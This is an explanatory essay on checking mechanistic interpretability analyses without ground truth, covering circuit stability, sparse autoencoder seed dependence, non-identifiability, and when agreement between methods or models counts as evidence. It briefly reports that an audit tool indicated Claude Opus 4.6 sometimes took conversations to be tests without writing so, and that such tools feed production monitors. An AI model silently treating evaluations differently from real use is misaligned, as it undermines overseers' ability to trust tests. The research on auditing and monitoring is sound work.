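# Internal consistency checks as evidence when no ground truth exists

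## Checking an analysis of a model when the right answer is unknown

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained model produces its behaviour by examining the numbers inside it. It produces claims about mechanism, such as that one direction in a network's internal state represents refusal, or that two particular components work together to continue a repeated phrase. A model analysis is such a claim together with the procedure used to reach it. Researchers almost never have the ground truth for a model analysis, meaning the correct answer, known independently of that analysis. They therefore rely on internal consistency checks, which use only the analysis's own outputs, reruns of it, and competing analyses.

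The induction circuit is a well-studied case. A language model given a text with a repeating pattern, such as A B C A B, tends to predict C next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual explanation. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) in a stack of layers, and components called attention heads carry information from one token position to another. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of the first C also contains information about the B before it. At the second B, a head in a later layer uses that information to attend to the position of the first C and retrieve C.

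There is good evidence that a pair of attention heads helps a two-layer, attention-only model learn from its context. Disabling the heads damages this ability, and they appear abruptly during training, just as the ability sharply improves. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models. If someone reports the same pair of heads in an eighty-layer model on similar evidence, there are far more ways for something else to explain the result.

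The claim about induction describes what the model's arithmetic accomplishes. A researcher with access to the model can read every weight (the numbers that training fixed) and rerun every step of the arithmetic, but the weights don't contain that description. Developers specify how a model learns and leave what it learns to the training process, so there is no design document to check the description against. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* contrasts this with ordinary machine learning, where developers score a model's predictions on real data against known answers. A hospital can check fracture-detection software against X-rays whose fractures are already on record, but it has no record of the true reasons for the software's decisions. The chapter concludes that only simulated data can supply something resembling such a record.

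This problem now matters in practice. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs in production, though the team does not yet think the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool's descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took a conversation to be a test without writing so. The researchers had no answer key to check this against, so they looked for corroboration from independent methods, which is the usual approach.

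### The methods whose results need checking

When a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, at each token position. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer's attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. The MLP transforms each position separately.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not whether the model uses it.

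Feature attribution gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a token, a score for its influence on the output. Many versions use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as that part changes. Different attribution methods can give substantially different scores for the same prediction. (The "features" in the name are parts of the input. Elsewhere in this field the word usually means something internal to the model, as in the next method.)

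A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers use SAEs because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions *D* and, for each activation vector *h*, computes a mostly zero list of strengths *z* such that *h* ≈ *Dz*. Standard training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the strengths. Each direction is called a feature, and a person or another model usually writes a label for it after reading the texts that activate it most. The training objective does not measure whether these labels are correct.

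Like an SAE, a transcoder uses sparse features, but it learns to approximate an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Researchers can therefore replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace how one feature affects another. Because the approximation is imperfect, a mechanism found in the transcoder may cover only part of what the MLP computes.

A circuit is a small subgraph of the model said to carry out a particular behaviour. Its nodes are attention heads, MLPs or features, and its edges are the information flow between them. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

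Ablation and activation patching are interventions, meaning deliberate changes to a model's internal values. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. If the behaviour suffers, the component was necessary for it. Activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded on a different input. For example, a researcher can run the model on a question about the capital of France, insert one component's activation from the same question about Italy, and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

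### Stability and validity

Stability is how little a result changes when someone repeats the analysis with new random seeds, data or settings. Validity is whether the result is true of the model. Barez and colleagues propose an evaluation framework that scores the two separately, with one dimension for robustness to seeds and paraphrases and another for whether the components cause the behaviour. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* uses "stability" differently, to mean that similar inputs to one model receive similar explanations.

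A very small network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in interpretability research, shows how much the two can differ. The input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output therefore always equals the input, and either node alone would be enough to produce it.

Suppose an analyst looks for the circuit with a pruning search that tries to remove *B* first and then *A*. Removing *B* changes nothing, so the search drops it. Removing *A* as well would leave the output stuck at 0, so the search keeps *A*. The search returns a one-node circuit with perfect faithfulness. It will return the same circuit with every random seed and on every dataset that contains both inputs, because neither the seed nor the choice among such datasets affects the search. The analyst reports that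 the network computes its output through *A* and that *B* plays no part.

This is false. Switching off *A* in the intact network does not change the output, because *B* still carries the input. Researchers see the same thing in larger models, and they use the term "hydra effect" for when other pathways compensate for the ablation of an apparently important component.

If the analyst had shuffled the order of removal, half the runs would have returned circuit *A* and half circuit *B*, which do not overlap. That instability would have been the useful finding. Repeating an analysis tests only the choices that vary between runs, and the analyst never thought to vary the order of removal, which determined the answer.

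### Four ways an analysis goes wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts failures into four kinds, and makes them precise by treating an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the model. The analyst chooses a distribution μ over questions about the model (including questions of the form "what would it output if this node were 1?"), a class of admissible explanations, and a measure *D* of the gap between two answers. The error of an explanation *e* is then its average gap from the model:

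L(e) = average over questions q drawn from μ of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Estimation error arises because the analyst has finite data and uses one random seed, so the explanation they find may differ from the one with the lowest true error. Seeds matter a lot for SAEs, which can learn different features from the same activations. Failing to correct for multiple testing is another source of estimation error. If an analyst tests 1,000 irrelevant features at the 5% level, about 50 will look significant.

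More data does not fix misspecification, because even the best explanation in the admissible class fits badly. An SAE can only build activations by adding up directions. Some models represent some things in ways that no sum of a few directions captures well, so the error stays high however long the SAE trains. The lowest achievable error is the residual risk, and the paper recommends that researchers report it.

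According to the paper, non-identifiability is the deepest of the four. A question is identifiable when the available evidence is compatible with only one answer. In the two-node network, if circuits are tested only on predicting the output for a given input, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have zero error. The empty circuit is wrong whenever *X* is 1. A preference for small circuits leaves {A} and {B} tied, and since swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, no preference that treats them alike can break the tie. Asking what happens when a node is forced to a fixed value does distinguish the circuits. When *A* is forced to 1, the real network outputs 1 whatever the input, but the circuit {B}, which ignores *A*, still outputs *X* and is wrong whenever *X* is 0. Forcing *B* to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}.

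Non-identifiability has two sources, which call for opposite remedies. Underspecification mainly affects methods that predict, such as probes, attribution and SAEs. Many explanations fit the same data, and the remedy is to admit fewer of them, by limiting a probe's capacity or requiring simplicity. Overdetermination mainly affects methods that intervene. The model contains several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour, as in the two-node network, and the analyst has to test it further with more targeted interventions. Running fewer tests never helps when some admissible explanation fits exactly, because dropping a test cannot rule out any explanation that already fits.

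It is less certain how much of this applies to real language models. The proof covers a network with two nodes, where it was obvious which interventions would separate the candidates. In a large network, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and the paper describes finding the interventions that tell them apart as an open problem. Its claim that the most common interpretability tasks are not identifiable is an interpretation of the field's published failures and is not supported by a general theorem.

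The paper gives some support to judging explanations by their usefulness. But even by that standard, uniqueness can be more than a philosophical concern. The analyst who settled on {A} had an explanation that was not unique and was also useless, at least for switching the behaviour off.

The remaining failure is a mismatch between the quantity an analysis is meant to estimate, called its estimand, and the quantity the analyst makes a claim about. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an experiment on place names in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. Linear probes predicted latitude and longitude from the model's activations, but the probe already explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates at layer 0, which holds only the stored vectors for the tokens, before any layer has processed them. The later layers do add some spatial structure, but the probe's raw score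 also reflects what the token vectors already contained, so it doesn't measure how much the layers work out about where places are.

The same suspicion applies to the text-producing tool in the Claude audit. One part turns an activation into a description, the other turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair only for recovering the original activation. Training does not check the claim of interest, that the model took the conversation for a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful descriptions. They argue that the descriptions can be trusted because separate evaluations found that the text grew more informative during training, and because other methods agree with it.

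### Which check exposes which failure

Five internal consistency checks are in common use, and each is sensitive to some of these failures and blind to others.

| Check | What it can expose | How a bad analysis can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition with new seeds, data and settings | Estimation error; non-identifiability, if the reruns vary the choice that selects among equally good answers | A constant bias repeats as reliably as a true result |
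| Null control: the same analysis on a system known to lack the thing sought, such as a network with random weights | Mismatch between measurement and claim; chance findings | Several incompatible explanations can all beat the control |
| The analysis's own statistics, such as sparsity and unexplained error | Misspecification | A close fit does not make an explanation the only one |
| Agreement between different methods | Non-identifiability, when rival answers fit equally well | The methods may share data, assumptions or code |
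| Transfer of interventions to new settings | Non-identifiability, because explanations that tie on old inputs can diverge on new ones; mismatch, when a correlation has been reported as a cause | A redundant pathway may be inactive in the new setting as well |

The false one-node circuit would pass many of these checks. Repeated runs produce exactly the same circuit, and its unexplained error is zero. The null control would not reveal the problem either, because a control network whose output ignores its input would return an empty circuit. A second pruning method with the same fixed order would give the same result as the first. A rival search that removes the nodes in a different order would expose the error, as would testing the pruned network's prediction, "no *A*, no output", in the intact network.

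## When agreement between analyses is evidence

Agreement from a second pruning search with the same fixed order would have been worthless. Agreement between analyses supports a claim only as far as it is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio:

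odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that an attention head contributes to some behaviour. The odds are 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. The analyst has two methods, and each gives a positive result for 80% of the heads that contribute and 20% of the heads that don't. A single positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so it raises the probability from 30% to 63%.

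How much a second positive result adds depends on how the two methods' errors are related. If the errors are independent, both methods give a positive result for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the heads that contribute and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is then 16, and the probability rises to 0.87. If the methods always make the same errors, the second result always matches the first and the probability stays at 0.63. If the methods give one shared answer half the time and independent answers the other half, both are positive for 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 72% of contributing heads and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 12% of the others, which gives a ratio of 6.

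| How the errors are related | Both positive, head contributes | Both positive, head does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.87 |
| Shared in half the cases | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 | 0.72 |
| Wholly shared | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Only false positives shared | 0.64 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 0.58 |

If the second method shares half its cases with the first, the analyst loses much more than half the benefit of adding it. It multiplies the odds by only 1.5, whereas an independent method would multiply them by another 4.

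Independence here means conditional independence. Once we fix whether the head really contributes, one method's result gives no information about the other's. Two good methods will often agree because both are usually right, so frequent agreement isn't in itself a sign of shared error. Agreement is weaker evidence when a mistake by one method makes the same mistake by the other more likely.

Shared false positives weaken the evidence from agreement the most. Suppose every refusal in an analyst's dataset opens with an apology. A probe and an attribution method could both pick out a feature that tracks apologies, and the analyst would report it as a refusal feature. If two methods share all their false positives but miss real effects independently, their agreement gives the claim a probability of 0.58, down from 0.63 after one positive result. The second method repeats every false positive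 but misses a fifth of the real effects, so its positive result is slight evidence against the claim.

Adding methods doesn't necessarily help. If three methods all give a common answer in half the cases, unanimous agreement has a likelihood ratio of 6.3. With ten methods, the ratio falls to 4.5, barely better than one method alone. Ten independent methods would rarely all detect even a real effect (0.8 to the tenth power is about 11%), so when all ten agree, it is most likely because they are giving a common answer.

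### Robustness and the problem of independence

Scientists debated when agreement between analyses counts as evidence long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. Every mathematical model of an animal population contains false simplifications, and a result may depend on them rather than on the biology. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) proposed treating a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all led to a similar result, Levins called it a robust theorem, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies."

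One of Levins's examples was that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. Two models agreed on this, one allowing only a few distinct environments and the other a continuum. But both assumed that evolution heads towards an optimum, and both ignored genetics. Levins therefore added a third model, with an explicit gene in two variants, because it dropped these shared simplifications.

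Levins also gave an example of agreement that should not persuade anyone. Two quite different systems of equations imply that populations with a high intrinsic growth rate are smaller on average. Levins traced both results to the same unintended effect of the growth parameter, which also speeds up population crashes. Adding a term for outside predation to the simpler model can reverse the result.

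The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea from models to measurement, experiment and reasoning in general. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes the use of several means to "triangulate" on one result as an old scientific tradition that had received little direct study. The argument for triangulation is that it improves reliability. If each step of a derivation has a probability *p* of error, a chain of *m* steps succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*, which shrinks as the chain grows. But *m* independent derivations of the same result, each with probability *p* of error, all fail with probability *p*^*m*. At *p* = 0.1, three independent derivations all fail one time in a thousand. Wimsatt also warns of illusory robustness, which arises when investigators presume independence on weak evidence and turn out to be wrong.

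In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, sets out their argument in three cases. If we know that one of the models is true and all of them imply a result, the result is true. If we know that every model is false, which is the usual case because all models simplify, their agreement doesn't make the result true. If we don't know whether any of them is true, their agreement proves nothing either. According to Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, Orzack and Sober concluded that robustness "lacks proper definition".

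Levins replied that a model is usually partly true and partly false. The models share a core, *C*, and differ in their simplifications, *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on. If *C* combined with each *V* implies the result, and the *V*s cover all the admissible alternatives, then *C* alone implies the result. Observation is still necessary to choose the core and to test what follows from it.

I think that reply works, though only for a narrower claim than the slogan suggests, because it leaves the truth of the core untouched.

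Two circuit-finding methods may both assume that switching off one component at a time reveals what that component does. Their agreement shows that a finding doesn't depend on their other choices, but it is no evidence for the assumption they share. Michael Weisberg is more favourable in *Robustness Analysis*, where he argues that robust theorems do have some confirmation once someone states their structure clearly.

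The debate has since turned to what "independent" could mean for models. Under one proposal, two simplifying assumptions are independent if, given that the result is true, the chance of deriving it with one assumption doesn't depend on the chance of deriving it with the other. The philosopher Margherita Harris argued that this condition is implausible. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* defends the benefits of robustness but concedes that models shown to be robust violate the condition, and that a result can't be assumed true just because a set of models implies it.

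Jonah Schupbach drops probabilistic independence and judges a new method by whether it can rule out a rival explanation of the earlier results. In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) examines the limits of this account when the methods are themselves models. Whatever its merits as a general theory, Schupbach's account suggests a sensible way to choose a second method, which is to write down the most likely way for the first result to be wrong and then pick a method that would give a different answer in that case. For the apology example, that means running the analysis on refusals that contain no apology.

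### When coherence raises probability

Analysts also gain confidence when different claims fit together. In the induction circuit, for instance, the later head needs the information that the earlier one supplies. Philosophers call this fit coherence. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, treat it as a property that, other things being equal, raises confidence in a set of claims when independent, partially reliable sources report them.

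Bovens and Hartmann proved in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* that a more coherent set of claims is not always better supported, even with everything else held equal. Their proof applies to any coherence ranking that covers sets of any size and depends only on the probabilities of the claims. Analysts therefore can't rely on such a ranking to pick the better supported explanation. Erik Olsson reached a similar conclusion by a logically unrelated proof.

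A small example shows how this can happen. Take two explanations, each made of three claims, with an independent positive report for every claim. Both explanations have a 0.3 prior probability of being entirely true. For explanation X, there is a 0.1 chance that exactly one claim is false and a 0.6 chance that all three are. For explanation Y, there is a 0.7 chance that exactly two claims are false. If each report has a likelihood ratio of *k*, every false claim divides the probability of seeing all three positive reports by *k*. The probability that the whole explanation is true is then:

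X: 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1/*k* + 0.6/*k*³)

Y: 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/*k*²)

X is ahead by 0.90 to 0.87 when *k* is 4, but Y is ahead by 0.98 to 0.97 when *k* is 10. The order changes at *k* = 6, so any fixed ranking of the two by coherence would be wrong for some sources. Critics of these impossibility results dispute what should count as holding other things equal, but in practice an analyst still can't tell how much to believe a tidy explanation without some idea of how reliable the methods behind it are.

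### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Without ground truth, the analyst doesn't know the 80% and 20% in the first example, but there are ways to estimate such rates from agreement. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this for patient records in which the true answers were unavailable. Their procedure estimates the probable true answers from the current estimates of the observers' error rates, then re-estimates the error rates from those answers, and repeats until the estimates settle.

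With three methods that each give a yes-or-no answer, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Assume that the errors are conditionally independent and symmetric, meaning that method *i* is right with the same probability *a*ᵢ whether the true answer is yes or no. Two methods agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement of *i* and *j* = *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ + (1 − *a*ᵢ)(1 − *a*ⱼ)

Now let *d*ᵢ = 2*a*ᵢ − 1, which is 0 for a method that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Substituting gives a simpler equation:

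2 × agreement − 1 = *d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ

Suppose methods 1 and 2 agree on 0.74 of the cases, 1 and 3 on 0.66, and 2 and 3 on 0.62. We can then calculate each method's accuracy without knowing any of the correct answers. The agreement rates give *d*₁*d*₂ = 0.48, *d*₁*d*₃ = 0.32 and *d*₂*d*₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the two products that contain *d*₁ and dividing by the third gives *d*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so *d*₁ is 0.8 and method 1 has an accuracy of 0.9. The same steps give *d*₂ = 0.6 and *d*₃ = 0.4, so methods 2 and 3 have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7.

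The equations have a second solution, because making all three *d*s negative leaves every product unchanged. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would fit equally well, so the analyst has to assume that the methods are better than guessing.

*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses the same product pattern to handle larger collections of classifiers. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical constraints. If two categories exclude each other and the classifiers assign an item to both, at least one classifier must be wrong. On four real datasets, the paper's estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy.

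Two methods can be enough to estimate error rates if the analyst has two populations. Hui and Walter's *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) considers two medical tests applied to two groups with different rates of disease. The six unknowns are each test's false positive and false negative rates and the prevalence in each group. Each group's results form a two-by-two table with three free proportions, so there are also six observed numbers. The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups and that the two tests' errors are independent given a person's true disease status.

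Hui and Walter's example compared two tuberculosis tests, the Mantoux and the Tine, on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated false negative rates of 3.4% for the Mantoux and 3.1% for the Tine. These were close to the rates of 3.0% and 3.3% found among 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by bacterial culture. However, those patients came from the same sanatorium study, so the check is not fully independent, and it covers only false negatives. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the Mantoux and the Tine both rely on a reaction in the skin of the arm.

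The three-method calculation can give wrong accuracies when the methods' errors are not independent. Suppose the true accuracies are still 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but methods 2 and 3 share some errors, so they agree on 0.70 of the cases instead of 0.62. The product *d*₂*d*₃ then appears to be 0.40, and the estimate for method 1 becomes *d*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.384, an accuracy of about 0.81. The estimated accuracies of methods 2 and 3 are about 0.89 and 0.76. The calculation underrates the independent method, overrates the two that share errors, and ranks method 2 above method 1.

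The analyst could not detect this from the data, because three unknown accuracies can fit three agreement rates exactly. A fourth method gives six rates for four unknowns, and the two extra equations provide a test, similar to overidentification tests in econometrics. If all errors are independent, *d*₁*d*₂ × *d*₃*d*₄, *d*₁*d*₃ × *d*₂*d*₄ and *d*₁*d*₄ × *d*₂*d*₃ must be equal. With an independent fourth method of accuracy 0.85, the errors shared by methods 2 and 3 would make these products 0.134, 0.134 and 0.224.

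Even this test misses an error that affects all the methods in the same way. Suppose every method detects apologies instead of refusals, and the two coincide 80% of the time. If the methods' errors in detecting apologies are independent, all the equations hold, but they yield each method's accuracy at detecting apologies. A method with an estimated accuracy of 0.9 would be right about refusal only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time.

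Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) observed this kind of failure in language models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accepted. Two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is, so the lower of their error rates is a ceiling on false agreement. They estimated that ceiling with Dawid and Skene's method. On claims about the sentiment of film reviews, false agreement exceeded the estimated ceiling in 51 of 78 pairs. The estimate held up better on some other datasets, but an analyst without labels wouldn't know which kind of dataset they had.

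### How often language models make the same mistakes

When attribution methods disagree about a prediction, the analyst at least learns that something needs explaining. Agreement, however, can hide a shared mistake. For example, language models write many of the labels for SAE features, and an analyst who asks a second model to confirm a label is relying on the two models to make different mistakes.

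Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with the one third expected if models picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably cluster on them too. But the errors were more alike among more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and architectures, so using better models is not an obvious way to make errors more independent.

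In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. As a rough comparison, earlier research typically put the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

Voting doesn't remove errors of this sort. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. If 15 voters were independent and each was right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time.

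Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used some models to judge others, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own developer or family. None of these experiments involved feature labels, but a model that grades another model's labels is doing a similar job, usually with less chance of anyone discovering the right answer.

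Reading a model's activations instead of its text might seem to offer a way out. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with linear probes trained to separate true claims from false ones. They split false agreement into two parts, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each reader accepts false claims and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors:

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

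After the text outputs were adjusted to be "true" as often as the probes' answers, false agreement was 13.3% for outputs and 9.1% for one type of probe. Nearly all the difference came from the first term, which was 9.3% for outputs and 5.4% for probes. The second term was 4.0% for outputs and 3.7% for probes. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.25 for outputs. Training the two probes in a pair on separate data made no real difference for this type of probe, and lowered the correlation by only 0.04 for another.

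In the attention head example, if the correlation of 0.28 applied to the methods' hits as well as their false positives, two positive results would have a likelihood ratio of about 8 instead of 16, and the probability would be 0.78 instead of 0.87.

Choosing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. For one type of probe, it lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For the other type, the correlation also fell, but false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is much more informative than knowing who developed the models.

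Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They paired each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, an auditor knows they share an error without knowing which claim is false. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, an auditor can count those 6 without labels. The other 4 look like agreement on the truth. The researchers proved that, without further assumptions, unlabelled verdicts can't establish a higher minimum for these shared errors than this count.

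An analyst could apply the same test to feature labels by asking two models whether a feature responds to legal text and, separately, whether it does not. The test is weakest for models that rarely contradict themselves. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, it caught 20% of the false agreement between probes trained on single claims, but only 5% when the probes were trained on both claims in each pair. Training on both claims had made the probes' answers more consistent, so more of their shared errors produced no contradiction.

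## Repeating the analysis with new seeds, data and settings

Running the same method again is easier than finding a second method with different errors. But every run shares the method's assumptions, so disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If two runs give different circuits for the same behaviour, the analyst can't present either one as the only explanation.

### What to vary

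It helps to vary one thing at a time, to find out which choices matter, and then several together.

| What to vary | How | What a changed result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Retrain from new starting weights, or with the training data in a new order | Training can settle on more than one answer |
| Data sample | Resample the dataset, or collect a new one | The result rests on too few examples |
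| Prompts | Paraphrase them | The result is tied to a wording |
| Corruption | Change the altered input used for patching, or the amount of noise added to it | The result holds for one comparison only |
| Thresholds and other settings | Move the cut-off for including a component, or average the scores differently | Many components are borderline |

A random seed can control the starting weights, the order of the training data, or both. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out that studies of SAE stability differ in which of these they vary, so their scores are not comparable. An analyst who reports results from "five seeds" should say what the seeds changed.

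### Matching one run to another

The features of an SAE come in no particular order, so feature 512 in one run is unrelated to feature 512 in the next. Analysts match features by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. The simpler rule pairs each feature in the first run with the closest feature in the second, but this can give two features the same match. One-to-one matching avoids this by using each feature only once. It chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently.

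The choice between the rules seems to matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that both rules picked nearly the same matched features, with an overlap of 0.978.

A common threshold for calling two features the same is a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. This is stricter than it sounds, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, the width of Pythia-160M, the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature.

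Circuits are easier to compare, because the edges in every run come from the same fixed set in the same model. The usual score is the Jaccard index, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union. Suppose two runs each return 20 edges and have 15 in common. The union contains 20 + 20 − 15 = 25 edges, so the Jaccard index is 15/25 = 0.6, even though the circuits share three quarters of their edges.

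Very different sets of results can have the same mean Jaccard index. For the two-node network, 100 runs with a shuffled order of removal would give a mean over all pairs of about 0.5. A noisy method would also score 0.5 if any two of its circuits shared two thirds of their edges. The analyst can tell these cases apart only by plotting the individual pairwise scores, which are all 0 or 1 in the first case.

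### How many runs, and what to report

Two runs are enough to reveal instability, but they provide little evidence about any particular feature. A feature that reappears in 70% of new runs has a 70% chance of passing a single comparison and only a 6% chance of passing all eight comparisons between an original run and eight new ones (0.7 to the eighth power). With 95 comparisons, the standard error of its estimated reappearance rate is about 5 percentage points. Rerunning a circuit search usually takes much less compute than retraining an SAE, so 100 runs is realistic for circuits.

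A useful report states what varied, how many runs there were, and which matching rule and threshold the analyst used. It gives the distribution of scores as well as the mean, alongside a measure of quality such as explained variance for an SAE or faithfulness for a circuit.

### How far SAE features depend on the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the feature directions. Paulo and Belrose matched the encoder and decoder directions separately. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

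By that standard, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of these orphan features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. A sensible label is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same feature. Any single run also probably misses features that an analyst would want.

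Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They proposed a score called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). After one-to-one matching of two SAEs with *n* features each, it is the average absolute cosine between partners:

PW-MCC = (1/*n*) × sum over matched pairs of |cos(*a*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ)|

On synthetic data, the score tracked how well the SAEs recovered the true features. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* most active features at each position, reached 0.80.

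Both results can hold, partly because one is an average cosine and the other is a share of features. If a third of the pairs were identical and the rest had cosines just below 0.7, the PW-MCC would be about 0.80, but only a third of the features would count as shared. Song and colleagues' data didn't follow this pattern. In their data, 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so their SAEs did agree more.

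Song and colleagues' SAEs had 16,384 features, an eighth as many as the Llama SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the number of features grows. Song and colleagues did not require the encoders to match. They also tried a range of settings and kept those with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is closer to the best available result than to a typical one. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs had 16,384 features too and were matched on the decoder alone. On average, a feature had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. The models differ, but this suggests that the number of features and the extra encoder test explain more of the gap than whether a study reports an average similarity or a share of matched features.

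Stability also varies widely between features in the same SAE. Song and colleagues found that the rarest features had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that the features involved in a rare behaviour are stable.

Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than the older kind, which penalises the sum of the feature strengths, but Song and colleagues found the opposite, and the disagreement remains unresolved. One possible reason, mentioned by Brzozowski and Chung, is that the studies had different numbers of dead features (those that never activate). Gerasimov and colleagues also found the older kind more stable, but it explained less of the variance. With about 62 features active at a time, almost all of its features reappeared, and its explained variance was 0.833. With 64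 active, about 10% of TopK features failed to reappear, and the explained variance was 0.892.

### Features that reappear and features that do not

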